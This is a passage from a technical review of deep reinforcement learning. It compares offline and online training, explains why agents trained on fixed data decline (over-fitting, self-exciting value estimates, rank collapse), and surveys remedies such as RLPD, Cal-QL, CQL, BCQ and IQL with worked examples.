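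Selecting the right recordings could in principle help. Balanced replay, an existing method, prioritises recorded moves that resemble the agent's current behaviour. *ROAD* (2026), which proposes a way to adjust the mixture of old and new data during training, criticises this method for treating the recordings as little more than a supplement to the agent's own data and neglecting what else they reveal about the environment. Selection also can't help if no recording contains the mistake that the agent is about to make.

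### Starting with recordings and then acting

Much practical work now combines recorded data with interaction. Some methods train an agent offline and then let it act, while others train an untrained network on both kinds of data from the start. *ROAD* reports that QT-Opt, an early system for robot manipulation, gradually raised the share of new data from 1% to 50%, and that several later methods use equal amounts of new and recorded data.

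*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) presents RLPD, a method that trains on equal shares of recorded and self-generated data, with no offline training phase. On 21 robot tasks, RLPD matched or clearly exceeded the best earlier results. After about 10,000 steps of its own play, it had typically caught up with agents that had trained offline. The exact proportion of recorded data made little difference, although reducing it from 50% to 25% helped slightly in one walking task and made learning slower and less consistent in tasks with rare rewards. The results with 100% recorded data led Ball and colleagues to stress that RLPD is "not an offline method". As in the experiment with separate buffers, some self-generated data made a large difference, but adding more beyond a certain point changed little.

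RLPD also needs a regulariser, though. Standard methods that trained on the even mixture sometimes produced value estimates that grew without limit. Ball and colleagues prevented this with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. If w is the vector of weights in the last layer, then, up to a constant,

|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖

for every state and action, including those that never appear in the data. The network can still overrate an unfamiliar action, but only within this limit, and the agent remains free to try it.

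In one test, RLPD had only 22 human demonstrations of tasks for a robot hand, yet it did better than earlier methods that had much more data. Without layer normalisation it made no progress on any of the tasks, although the agent still generated half of every batch itself. The same proportion had been enough to eliminate the tandem effect in Atari games.

*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) found that acting can even destroy a skill an agent has learned offline. The work started from conservative Q-learning (CQL), which adds a penalty that lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data. This protects an offline agent from overrated actions but can make all the estimates far too low.

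Suppose the agent's preferred action is worth 0.8 but CQL estimates it at 0.2. When the agent begins to act, it tries an alternative worth 0.4 and estimates it correctly. The worse action now looks twice as good, so the agent switches to it. In the experiments, agents lost much of their skill in this way and spent many steps recovering it. With one narrow dataset, the CQL agent never recovered.

Cal-QL stops the penalty from pushing an estimate below the return that the recorded player achieved. If that return is 0.5 in the example, the penalty can no longer hold the estimate for the preferred action at 0.2, so the agent does not switch to an alternative worth 0.4. On 11 tasks, Cal-QL agents scored an average of 44 out of 100 after offline training and 90 after a second phase in which they also acted. Recordings supplied half of each batch in that phase for most tasks, and a quarter for the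 kitchen tasks.

Nakamoto and colleagues also compared Cal-QL with two other agents that used the same proportions of recorded and new data. An agent that kept the ordinary CQL penalty improved its average score from 42 to 71. Another started with CQL but dropped the penalty when it began to act, and its average score fell from 42 to 29. The share of self-generated data was the same for all three agents, so it cannot explain why one got worse while the others improved. A larger share did not always help, either. An agent that trained only on data it generated itself scored 4, because most of these tasks reward only success and it rarely succeeded.

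Calibration did not always matter. CQL and Cal-QL performed about equally well when the recorded data were diverse, and CQL scored slightly higher, 96 to 90, on a separate set of walking and running tasks. A regulariser seems to help interaction most when the recorded data are narrow.

Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a rule about what to keep when an agent starts acting. One method, Warm-Start RL, keeps the policy from offline training but discards the recorded data. It collects new data for a short period without training, then trains only on data it has generated itself. Another method, RLPD, keeps the recorded data but starts with a new network. Warm-Start RL was much better at guiding a four-legged robot through a large maze, while RLPD was much better at moving a ball with a robot hand.

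Li and colleagues propose keeping whichever is stronger, the policy or the data, judging the data by the average return of the recorded games. Across 63 combinations of dataset and offline training method, this rule predicted the outcome correctly in 45 cases and predicted the opposite in only three. It was most accurate when one was clearly stronger than the other. It was correct in 24 of the 32 cases where the policy was stronger and 19 of the 23 where the data were.

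Those 32 cases are also relevant to the first half of the conjecture. In each of them, an agent trained only on a fixed dataset played substantially better than the average game in that dataset. The offline methods were either copying or forms of Q-learning with explicit constraints, so these agents fall under the exception for strong regularisation. In another 23 cases, which used the same methods on different tasks and data, offline training produced a policy clearly worse than the recorded play.

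## Long training runs: does the decline resemble over-fitting?

If the decline of passive agents resembles over-fitting, as Ostrovski and colleagues suggested, an agent's return should fall while its loss on the training data keeps improving. Its loss on held-out data should rise, and more data from the same source should largely fix the problem.

Checking the held-out loss requires a loss to measure. Methods that bootstrap usually minimise the square of the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error, which is the difference between a target and the current estimate:

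TD error = r + γ Q̄(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here Q̄ is an older copy of the network and a′ is the action the agent prefers in the next state. Researchers can compute this error on moves kept out of training, but it is a weaker check than a classifier's held-out loss because the target contains the agent's own estimate. Suppose every reward in a game is 0 and the network values every action at 10. With γ = 0.99, every target is 9.9. The TD error is only −0.1 on all moves, held out or not, although every estimate is wrong by 10.

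### Ten times as much expert data

In 2019 Kumar and colleagues tested whether more data of the same kind would help. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains an actor and a value network much as DDPG does but also rewards the actor for varying its actions. The agents learned from recordings of an expert controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Every run failed, with negative returns but large, positive value estimates.

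Kumar (2019), in *Data-driven deep reinforcement learning*, a blog post about the experiment, adds that an agent with 100,000 recorded moves played worse the longer it trained. An agent with 10,000 moves also failed, so ten times as much data did not prevent the failure, and Kumar and colleagues concluded that it only "resembles overfitting".

The experiment is good evidence that the decline wasn't caused by the network memorising chance features of a small sample. Gaps in the data could still be the cause, because a longer recording of the same expert adds very little about the actions the expert avoids.

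The breadth of the data mattered more than the amount for agents such as TD3, a refinement of DDPG with no special protection for fixed data. TD3 failed on expert recordings but often did well on recordings of a random player. A random player tries every action, so the agent has no unfamiliar actions to overrate.

In other experiments, the breadth of the data is harder to separate from its amount. Gulcehre and colleagues trained DQN agents on random subsets of recorded Atari moves, from 5% of the moves to all of them. Agents with 5% of the data performed very badly, and those with larger shares did considerably better. There were exceptions, such as *Zaxxon*, where an agent with half the data outperformed one with all of it. They treat the size of the subset as a rough measure of coverage. If so, more data helped because it included more situations and actions, which a longer recording of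 one expert would not.

Kumar and colleagues also proposed a remedy, BEAR, which restricts the agent to actions that the recorded player had a reasonable chance of taking. BEAR agents learned from random, mediocre and expert data, but their performance sometimes declined in long runs. Kumar and colleagues called for a rule for deciding when to stop training.

### When to stop training

Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule for telling over-fitting from under-fitting, mainly for conservative Q-learning (CQL). They say that an agent with poor return is over-fitting if its training loss is very low and under-fitting if its training loss is very high. This loss includes CQL's penalty on unfamiliar actions.

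This definition replaces the held-out loss with the return, which is what users of a robot care about. It therefore covers cases that a statistician would not call over-fitting. For example, the forked copies that played terribly would count as over-fitted, even though they predicted the frozen player's returns accurately, including in new games.

Measuring the return would require the robot to act, so Kumar and colleagues watch a substitute, the average estimated value of the recorded moves. In a run that over-fits, this average first rises and then falls. The reason lies in CQL's penalty, which is proportional to

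(average Q of the actions with high estimates) − (average Q of the recorded actions)

Minimising the penalty pushes the first average down and the second up. The agent prefers actions with high estimates, so the penalty mostly lowers the estimates for the agent's own choices. Those estimates are also used in the targets for earlier moves, so after enough training the values of the recorded moves fall as well. By then, the recorded action usually has the highest estimate in its state, and the agent drifts back towards imitating the recorded player.

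The rule is to use the agent saved at the checkpoint where the average peaks. If the average is 3, 7, 9, 8 and 5 at five successive checkpoints, that is the third, though the fourth may be better if the actor learns more slowly than the value network.

To detect under-fitting, Kumar and colleagues check whether the TD error or the penalty is still large. They judge the size of the TD error by dividing it by 1 − γ to estimate the error in the values. In the example with zero rewards, the estimate is 0.1/0.01 = 10, which is correct. They also suggest training a more powerful model to see whether the losses fall.

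The whole workflow, which includes changes to the network and the regulariser, raised the success rate from zero to 70% on two tasks with a real robot arm. The stopping rule has a narrower scope than early stopping in supervised learning, because it compares checkpoints from one run and does not predict how well any of them will perform. It also depends on how CQL works. In some of the SAC runs on HalfCheetah, the estimated values grew without limit, so there would have been no peak at which to stop.

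With CQL's penalty, long training can make the learned values too low, rather than far too high as can happen without a penalty. The agent gets worse in both cases, so a regulariser that prevents runaway overestimation may not be enough to make indefinite training safe.

### Too many updates on an agent's own data

Agents that interact with their environment can also train too much on too little data. The *update-to-data ratio* is the number of training updates per move the agent makes. The usual ratio is 0.25 for DQN and 1 for SAC. A higher ratio should let an agent learn more from each move, which would be valuable for robots, but in practice it often makes the agent worse.

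A high ratio means that training reuses each move many times. If each batch contains 256 moves and the buffer keeps everything, a ratio of 20 draws each move about 5,000 times on average, compared with about eight times for an ordinary DQN agent.

Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, looked for the cause of the damage. They trained SAC agents on simulated control tasks and focused on one where a fish swims to a target, because high ratios did the most harm there.

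Agents with high ratios might perform worse because they collect poor data. To test this, Li and colleagues recorded a successful agent and fed its moves, in their original order, to new agents that did not act. The new agents received the same moves at the same pace and differed only in how often they trained on them. Higher ratios still led to worse performance. Li and colleagues then shuffled the recording, so that the kind of data no longer changed over time, and got a similar result.

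They also checked whether the network overrated actions by measuring how much higher it rated the agent's preferred actions than the recorded ones. This difference grew as performance fell in some tasks but hardly changed in the fish task, so overrated actions could not fully explain the decline.

Held-out TD error matched the failures better. As the ratio rose in the fish task, TD error on training moves mostly fell, except at the highest ratio of 20. Meanwhile, TD error on held-out moves rose and the return got worse. More data of the same kind also helps, since a lower ratio means more new moves for the same number of updates. The fish agents therefore showed all the symptoms of over-fitting.

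Li and colleagues call high held-out TD error the "main culprit" in general, but their evidence for this is weaker. They used several indicators to choose among ratios of 1, 3, 9 and 20, and ranked each choice by the return it gave, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). A random choice would average 2.5. In the fish task, held-out TD error averaged 1.36, while the other indicators averaged between 2.2 and 2.5. Across seven tasks, however, it averaged 1.61 and the next best indicator 1.70, with standard errors of about 0.05. They also acknowledge that unfamiliar actions may accompany or even cause the apparent over-fitting.

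Their experiments with regularisers support the diagnosis somewhat more directly. They tried weight decay, dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training) and several others. None worked on every task, but those that improved performance also tended to reduce held-out TD error. Li and colleagues then trained several agents on a shared buffer, each with a different regulariser, and always let the agent with the lowest held-out TD error act. This often matched or beat the best single regulariser, without requiring anyone to identify it in advance.

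An ordinary SAC agent generates all of its own data and still gets worse when it trains too often on each move. Interaction alone therefore does not prevent over-fitting, which matters for the remedy Ostrovski and colleagues proposed. The tandem and ensemble experiments suggested that the number of new moves matters more than the self-generated share of the batch, and the results with high ratios also suggest this.

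### When an estimate raises its own target

Over-fitting does not explain why the value estimates on HalfCheetah exploded. A classifier trains on fixed labels, so nothing drives its outputs to grow without limit. In *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) attribute such explosions to "self-excitation", in which training raises an estimate, which in turn raises that estimate's own target.

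Consider a single recorded move with reward r and estimated value q. The agent's preferred action in the next state is missing from the data, so its estimate changes only as a side effect of other training. Suppose that each unit added to q adds κ to that estimate and that both estimates start at 0. The target for the recorded move is then r + γκq. If each update moves the estimate all the way to its target, then

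qₖ₊₁ = r + γκ qₖ

Let r be 1 and γ be 0.99. If κ is 0.5, then γκ is 0.495, and successive updates give estimates of 1, 1.50, 1.74 and so on, settling at 1/(1 − 0.495), or about 1.98. If κ is 1.1, then γκ is 1.089. The estimates start at 1, 2.1 and 3.3, and pass 50,000 by the hundredth update, even though the reward never changes.

The estimate is stable when γκ is below 1 and diverges when it is above 1. A lower learning rate η only slows the divergence, because each update multiplies the TD error by 1 + η(γκ − 1), which exceeds 1 whenever γκ does. The training loss therefore grows along with the estimates, whereas in over-fitting it falls.

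Self-excitation requires bootstrapping, because a Monte Carlo target stays fixed when the estimate changes. An agent that interacts with its environment can interrupt self-excitation by trying the overrated action.

In a real network, κ depends on how strongly the two estimates share weights. Researchers measure this with the *neural tangent kernel*,

k(x, x′) = ∇Q(x) · ∇Q(x′)

where x and x′ are state-action pairs and ∇Q is the gradient of an estimate with respect to the network's weights. A large k(x, x′) means that training on x also changes the estimate for x′ a lot. For one recorded pair x, followed by the next state and preferred action x*, κ is k(x*, x)/k(x, x).

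A dataset contains many moves that all affect one another. Yue and colleagues therefore compute the matrix

A = γ G(X*, X) − G(X, X)

where X contains all the recorded pairs, X* contains the pairs that follow them, and G is a table of kernel values. With a single move, A is just k(x, x) × (γκ − 1), which is positive exactly when γκ is above 1. With many moves, the test is whether the largest eigenvalue of A is positive. If it is, some pattern of errors across the dataset amplifies itself and the estimates diverge. Yue and colleagues call this eigenvalue the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure, or SEEM.

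Yue and colleagues used the theory to forecast when a training run would crash. For a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent, the theory predicts that 1 divided by the size of the TD error falls in a straight line, and the error becomes infinite when that line reaches zero. They fitted a line to steps 450 to 500 of a run, and it reached zero at step 605. When they let the run continue, the network's weights and outputs stopped being valid numbers at that step.

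This prediction is unusually precise for a theory of deep networks, but its conditions are restrictive. The agent's preferred actions must have stopped changing and the kernel must have settled into a stable pattern. Both happened in all the environments tested, for reasons that are not fully understood. The analysis also leaves out the slowly updated target network that most agents use, and it does not cover agents that keep collecting data. With Adam, the more common optimiser, the estimates explode more slowly, and in a three-layer network they grew with the cube of the training time.

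κ can be above 1 because the networks in these experiments extrapolate in nearly straight lines far from the data, so a slight change in slope at the recorded actions can become a large change in output at extreme ones. In an illustration with two inputs, changing the output at one point changed the output at a distant point about 4.5 times as much. The agents' preferred actions also tended to move to the edge of the permitted range, for example turning a joint as hard as possible. An Atari agent picks from a short list of actions and has no such edge, which may be one reason runaway estimates were less common in the tandem experiments.

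Weight decay and dropout, two standard remedies for over-fitting, did almost nothing to stop self-excitation in a test on a simulated walking robot. Layer normalisation stopped it by weakening the link between recorded actions and distant ones.

A larger dataset can prevent a failure that has little to do with memorising examples, so improvement with more data does not by itself show over-fitting. Yue and colleagues trained several offline methods on a random 10% or 1% of the moves in standard robot datasets. Performance fell sharply at 10% and collapsed almost completely at 1%, and the values diverged with every method, including those designed for fixed data. They point out that a complete recording also contains the move after each move, so training directly corrects a value in the next state. In a random 1% sample, that next move is missing 99% of the time, which leaves the targets much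 less constrained.

### Networks that lose features

*Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) argues that long training with bootstrapping makes a network too simple, whereas over-fitting usually means that a network is too flexible for its data.

The last hidden layer of a value network outputs a list of numbers, its *features*, and the estimated values are weighted sums of them. If many features always rise and fall together, the network has fewer distinct features than it seems. Kumar and colleagues count them with the *effective rank*. They compute the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the features on a sample of data, which measure the strength of each independent pattern, and sort them from largest to smallest. The effective rank is the smallest k for which

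σ₁ + … + σₖ ≥ 0.99 × (σ₁ + … + σ_d)

where d is the number of features. If the strengths are 60, 30, 9.5 and 0.5, the first three make up 99.5% of the total, so the effective rank is 3.

In offline Atari agents with 512 features, the effective rank often ended between 20 and 100. It rose or held steady early in training, then dropped, and the return usually dropped with it. The same happened in agents that interacted with the game but made many updates per move. A dataset four times as large, with much broader coverage, did not prevent the drop in rank. In *Seaquest*, the TD error rose as the rank fell because the network became less able to fit its own targets, which differs from over-fitting, where a network fits its training targets closely.

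Kumar and colleagues attribute the rank collapse to bootstrapping. The rank collapsed when a network estimated the value of a fixed policy with bootstrapped targets, but not when it trained on Monte Carlo returns. Starting each round of fitting with a new network did not help, because the targets still came from the previous network.

Their mathematical analysis suggests why. In a simplified version, each pattern in the value estimates has a number s between 0 and 1, the fraction of it that remains after a round of fitting and discounting. Repeated rounds multiply the pattern's strength by 1 + s + s² + …, which approaches 1/(1 − s). A pattern with s = 0.98 ends up 50 times as strong, while one with s = 0.5 only doubles. Patterns with high s gradually dominate the rest, and the effective rank falls.

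Gulcehre and colleagues tested this explanation in a much larger set of experiments. They confirmed that rank and return are correlated in a narrow range of settings, particularly in networks with ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. When they varied the settings more widely, the correlation disappeared. Some networks with collapsed rank played as well as the best, and some with high rank played badly. Adding a training objective to keep the rank high made the agents worse when it was weighted heavily enough to have that effect.

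Their forked experiments are the most relevant to passive learning. The copies played worse over time even though their rank stayed about level under Q-learning and rose under regression on returns. Rank collapse may harm some long runs, but it cannot be the general reason passive copies lose their skill.

Gulcehre and colleagues describe up to three phases in offline Q-learning. Agents first learn simple behaviours with low returns, then more complex ones with high returns. In the third phase, which not every run reaches, the rank collapses and the return often does too. In supervised learning, over-fitting typically follows the second phase, but they "could not find any evidence of over-fitting" in these agents and describe the third phase as under-fitting.

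They link this phase to "dead" ReLU units, which output zero for every input. High learning rates produce more of them. Networks trained only to copy recorded actions also had units die and lost rank at high learning rates, so bootstrapping is not the only cause. Q-learning networks, however, collapsed at lower learning rates.

Gulcehre and colleagues ran some of the longest offline experiments in this literature, training some agents for 20 million updates and others for 100 million. A typical run on the same data lasts two million. They report that suitable settings can avoid the third phase. But when they extended training from one million to 20 million updates, the learning rates that best preserved rank became lower, as agents with high rates collapsed and slower ones caught up. A low learning rate may therefore only postpone the collapse. Even runs of this length do not show what happens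 when training continues "indefinitely".

### High update ratios with newer networks

Researchers can now train on each move much more often. According to *R2R2* (2026), standard methods kept the update-to-data ratio at 1 to avoid over-fitting, while recent ones favour about 20. To make the higher ratio workable, recent methods use regularisers such as dropout and normalisation, groups of value networks, or extra data from a learned model of the environment.

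Repetition is still harmful without such help. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) reports that over-fitting increases with the ratio and that smaller batches counteract it, because training then draws each move fewer times. We would expect this if agents over-fit in the ordinary sense.

In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025), Fu, Rybkin and colleagues also varied the width of the network's hidden layers, from 256 to 4,096 units, in agents trained on simulated control tasks. In a task where a humanoid robot crawls, larger batches reduced the TD error on training moves at every width, but in narrow networks they eventually raised the error on held-out moves. Wider networks had lower errors on both kinds of moves and tolerated larger batches.

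Wide networks can memorise more, so they should have been more at risk if memorisation were the cause. Fu and colleagues call the effect "TD-overfitting" and attribute it to poor targets. A small network has to treat many situations alike, so an update that fits some moves also shifts the estimates for others, including those used as targets. Large batches make each update fit these poor targets more closely.

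They tested this with a design based on the tandem experiments. A second, passive network learned to fit the main network's targets but had no influence on them. The passive network had a high held-out error at every size when the main network was small, but even a smaller passive network did well when the main network was large. The quality of the targets therefore mattered more than the capacity of the network that fitted them.

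This is compatible with Ostrovski and colleagues' finding that passive agents failed even with targets from a successful active agent. Fu and colleagues measured errors on held-out moves from the same source as the training data, while Ostrovski and colleagues let the passive agent choose its own moves. Good targets can improve predictions for familiar moves without improving the agent's choices.

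*Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Zhuang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary regression with bootstrapping in a small artificial problem. Training could adjust every weight in some networks. In others, the initial weights W₀ stayed frozen and training could add only BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the tightest restriction cuts the number of adjustable weights from 262,144 to 1,024.

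When the networks trained directly on the true values, the unrestricted one was the most accurate. When they bootstrapped from off-policy data, the ranking reversed, and the most tightly restricted network had the lowest error. The restriction apparently limited the damage from unreliable, moving targets. It did not help by matching the network's capacity to the difficulty of the problem, since the true values were the same in both cases. Zhuang and colleagues also found that restrictions of this kind improved performance on most of the robot tasks they tried.

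Another common remedy is to reset the network periodically and retrain it on the same buffer. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey, describes resets as a way to counter "primacy bias", agents' tendency to over-fit their earliest experience. High ratios make this bias worse, and resets improved performance at high ratios in Atari games and control tasks. If a new network can learn well from a buffer on which the old one had stopped improving, the old network's training history must have been part of the problem, along with any gaps in the data.

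The best ratio of updates to moves depends on the task and the algorithm. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) found that more updates per move consistently helped in the Atari game *BankHeist*, while performance in *Breakout* peaked at a low ratio. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reports that doubling the ratio from one update every eight moves to one every four made its agents worse. It suggests two possible causes, over-fitting and more frequent policy changes, which leave fewer moves from each version of the policy in the buffer. But ordinary Double-DQN did not benefit from the lower ratio.

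### Where the comparison with over-fitting breaks down

The failures in these studies have different symptoms:

| Failure | Training loss as play gets worse | Loss on held-out moves from the same source | More data of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary over-fitting (classifier) | Falls | Rises | Largely cures it |
| Too many updates per move (fish task) | Mostly falls | Rises | Helps |
| Accurate prediction of returns, poor play (forked agents) | Stays low | Probably stays low | Does not help |
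| Self-excitation | Grows | Probably grows | Helps if it includes the moves that follow |
| Rank collapse | Can rise | Unclear | Did not prevent it in Atari |

The decline most resembles over-fitting in agents that train too often on each move, and it occurs even when they generate all their own data. The resemblance is weakest in the forked agents, which are the main evidence that fixed distributions are harmful, because a larger sample of the frozen player's games still couldn't supply what those games left out.

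A closer analogy is a classifier trained on daytime photographs of animals and then used on photographs taken at night. More daytime photographs would barely help, and testing on held-out daytime photographs would not reveal the problem. A greedy agent is in a worse position because it favours actions whose value it overestimates, as if someone had picked night photographs that the classifier gets wrong.

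Which remedies we should expect to work depends on whether the decline comes from over-fitting or from gaps in the data. Early stopping, weight decay and a larger sample are sensible responses to over-fitting. If gaps are the cause, the agent needs broader data, or a method that keeps it away from actions the data barely cover.

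## Large datasets and regularised methods that learn without acting

Researchers have dealt with gaps in two ways, by training on broader data and by keeping the agent away from actions that the data barely cover. Both often work, and their success is the best evidence against a sweeping reading of the conjecture, that every deep agent trained on fixed data for long enough ends up playing badly.

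### The full record of an agent's training

Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2020), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained five DQN agents on each of 60 Atari games, for 200 million frames per agent, and recorded everything the agents did. An agent acts once every four frames, so each of the 300 recordings contains about 50 million moves, from nearly random play at the start to skilled play at the end. New agents then trained on the recordings without acting.

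Ordinary DQN beat the fully trained online agent in only a few games. QR-DQN, which estimates the spread of possible returns, beat it in most, although nothing in the algorithm keeps it close to the recorded actions. Agarwal and colleagues also devised random ensemble mixture (REM), a network with many value estimates Q₁, …, Q_K for each action. Each update trains a random average of them,

Q(s, a) = α₁Q₁(s, a) + … + α_K Q_K(s, a)

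where the weights α are random and sum to 1. If one estimate is far too high by accident, the others dilute it. After five times as many updates as the online DQN agent had made, REM scored higher than offline QR-DQN. Its gain over online DQN was also larger than that of C51, a strong agent that learns by interacting.

In a 2020 Google blog post of the same title, Agarwal and colleagues also report a test using only the first 20 million frames of each recording, from when the DQN agents were still weak. QR-DQN and REM outperformed the best policy in those data.

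Agarwal and colleagues report that these agents played worse after too many updates, which they too compared to over-fitting. They tested the agents in the game and stopped training early to avoid this. As they acknowledge, a truly offline method would have to decide when to stop without playing the game.

### Data from a single player

*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) reported much worse results for the same algorithms. For each of nine Atari games, the researchers trained one DQN agent for ten million steps, froze it and recorded another ten million steps of its play. The frozen agent chose a fifth of its moves at random in 80% of episodes and almost none in the rest. DQN, QR-DQN and REM all did poorly when trained on these data. QR-DQN did best, but it generally scored below the noisy agent that had generated the data.

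Dataset size cannot explain why these agents succeeded while those in the single-player benchmark failed, because the successful agents had half as much data. Ostrovski and colleagues had suspected that size explained why their own passive agents did so much worse than those of Agarwal and colleagues. But QR-DQN and REM still roughly matched the fully trained online agent with a random 10% of each full recording, which is about five million moves. The first 20 million frames also amount to five million moves. Performance did collapse with 1% of the recordings.

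The more likely explanation is that the full recordings come from many policies. One player's random moves cover single departures from its habits well, but they rarely cover a long series of departures. A player with 18 actions that chooses 20% of its moves at random will make five particular unusual moves in a row about once in six billion attempts. An earlier version of the agent may have preferred those moves and made them in every game, in which case the full training record includes their results.

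Some algorithms fail even on diverse data. DDPG failed on the "final buffer" for the one-legged robot, although that dataset was also a full training record, with extra noise. Agarwal and colleagues found that on large, diverse robot datasets, TD3 did about as well as a method designed for fixed data. TD3 differs from DDPG mainly in using the lower of two value estimates in its targets, which makes it less prone to overrating actions.

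### Restricting or penalising unfamiliar actions

Real records often come from one fixed policy, such as a hospital's standard practice, so researchers have also looked for methods that work on narrow data. The most direct is batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto, Meger and Precup introduced together with the idea of extrapolation error. In the simpler version for Atari, a network G learns to copy the recorded player, so that G(a | s) estimates how often the player takes action a in state s. The agent then takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) among those for which

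G(a | s) / maxₐ′ G(a′ | s) > τ

The benchmark used τ = 0.3. If the player fires on 60% of its visits to a state, moves left on 30% and takes each of the other actions on less than 1%, the ratios are 1, 0.5 and less than 0.02, so the agent may only fire or move left. BCQ applies the same rule to the maximum in the training target, so an overrated unfamiliar action cannot inflate the values of recorded ones. The method is ordinary Q-learning when τ is 0 and copies the player when τ is 1.

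BCQ beat every other method in all nine games of the benchmark, but in most it only matched the frozen player without its added noise. Fujimoto and colleagues describe this as closer to "robust imitation" than to true reinforcement learning. The restriction rules out unfamiliar actions whether they are good or bad.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead leaves all actions available. Its penalty on high estimates, averaged over the recorded pairs (s, a), is

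α × [ log Σₐ′ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The first term in the brackets is a smooth version of the highest estimate in the state. Suppose a recorded action has an estimate of 1.0 and the network overrates an unfamiliar one at 1.2. The penalty pushes the unfamiliar estimate down with a force of 0.55α and the recorded one up with the same force. If the unfamiliar estimate falls to 0, the force drops to 0.27α. CQL makes choices safer but value estimates less accurate, and the comparison with Cal-QL showed that estimates that are too low can make an agent lose its skill once it starts to act.

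*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares these methods on simplified Atari games with several kinds of data. The table gives normalised scores for *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*; higher scores are better.

| Game and data | Copying | DQN | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout*, random player | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| *Breakout*, training record | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
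| *Breakout*, expert | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| *Space Invaders*, random player | 0.05 | 1.18 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| *Space Invaders*, training record | 0.62 | 1.29 | 1.25 | 1.26 |

On the expert data for *Breakout*, DQN learned almost nothing, while BCQ and CQL did about as well as copying. On the training record, BCQ and CQL clearly beat copying, so a restricted agent can improve on its data when the data contain some variety. In *Space Invaders* the restrictions were unnecessary, since plain DQN learned to play well even from a random player's moves. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that training fails on "(almost) any" fixed data, at least in small games.

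### Staying close to the recorded player

Where actions are continuous, such as the force on a robot's joint, an agent cannot check a list of permitted actions. TD3+BC instead adds a copying term to TD3. Its actor μ minimises

−α Q̄(s, μ(s)) + ‖μ(s) − a‖² / n

where a is the recorded action, n is the number of joints or other controls, and Q̄ is the estimated value, rescaled to a standard size. Suppose there is one control and the estimated value rises by 1 for each unit the action moves away from the recorded one. The best compromise is then to move α/2 units. The agent moves that far whether the rise in value is real or an error, so the term limits mistakes and improvements equally.

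Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) show in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* that the copying term pulls the actor towards the average recorded action, which can be a poor choice. If a driver passed an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the average action would be to drive straight into it.

A related approach multiplies the recorded player's probabilities by a factor that depends on value:

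π(a | s) ∝ π̂(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / β)

Here π̂ is a copy of the recorded player. Suppose the player takes one action 99.9% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, and the network overrates the rare action by 0.2 relative to the common one. With β = 0.1, the agent takes the rare action on only 0.7% of visits, whereas a greedy agent might take it every time. A smaller β allows more improvement over the recorded player but also more error.

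*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula only when the agent acts. One network, the policy, learns to copy the data, and another learns values, which are then used to steer the policy towards actions with higher estimated values. The policy is not trained on these values, so training never adjusts it to exploit their errors. The method was competitive with the best methods that train the policy on values, and it kept improving with larger networks.

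### Learning only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids asking the network about unfamiliar actions during training. It learns a second function, V(s), for the value of a state, and uses it in the target for Q:

Q(s, a) moves towards r + γ V(s′)

V has to reflect good actions, since the agent is meant to outperform the player, but IQL computes it from recorded actions only. It minimises the squared difference between Q(s, a) and V(s), weighted by τ when Q is higher than V and by 1 − τ when it is lower. (This τ is unrelated to the threshold in BCQ.) Suppose the player took two actions equally often in some state, one worth 1.0 and the other 0.5. With τ = 0.5, V is their average, 0.75. With τ = 0.9, V is 0.95, close to the value of the better action.

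To obtain a policy, IQL copies the recorded actions with weights proportional to exp(h × (Q(s, a) − V(s))). With h = 10, the better action in this example gets 148 times the weight of the worse one. IQL can therefore combine the best parts of different recorded games. But it does not learn to take actions that are absent from the data, and it will seldom choose a good action that is very rare there.

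### One step of improvement

Q-learning alternates between estimating values and improving the policy, and each improvement moves the policy further from the data. An agent can instead estimate the value of the recorded player's policy, for example with SARSA, and improve on it only once.

The forked copies that trained with SARSA did this, and their play collapsed. However, their single step was unrestricted, because they took whichever action had the highest estimate. A safer version draws N actions from a network that copies the player and takes the one with the highest estimate. In the earlier calculation, five slightly worse actions made up 1% of the data, and the greedy agent preferred one of them in 88% of states. With the same errors in its estimates, an agent that draws ten actions from a perfect copy would choose one of them only about 3% of the time, because its draws would rarely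 include any of them.

The values assume the recorded player takes over again after one action, so an action that helps only if the agent also plays better afterwards will look no better than it was for the player.

Choi and colleagues studied whether fixed data can support more than one such step. In their method, the first actor stays close to the recorded actions, the second stays close to the first, and so on. TD3+BC is the case with a single actor. They compared chains of one to four actors on nine simulated locomotion tasks, using a range of total step sizes T. A large T means a weak pull towards the reference. With four actors, each takes a step of size T/4.

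| Total step size | One actor (TD3+BC) | Four actors |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| Above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| Above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

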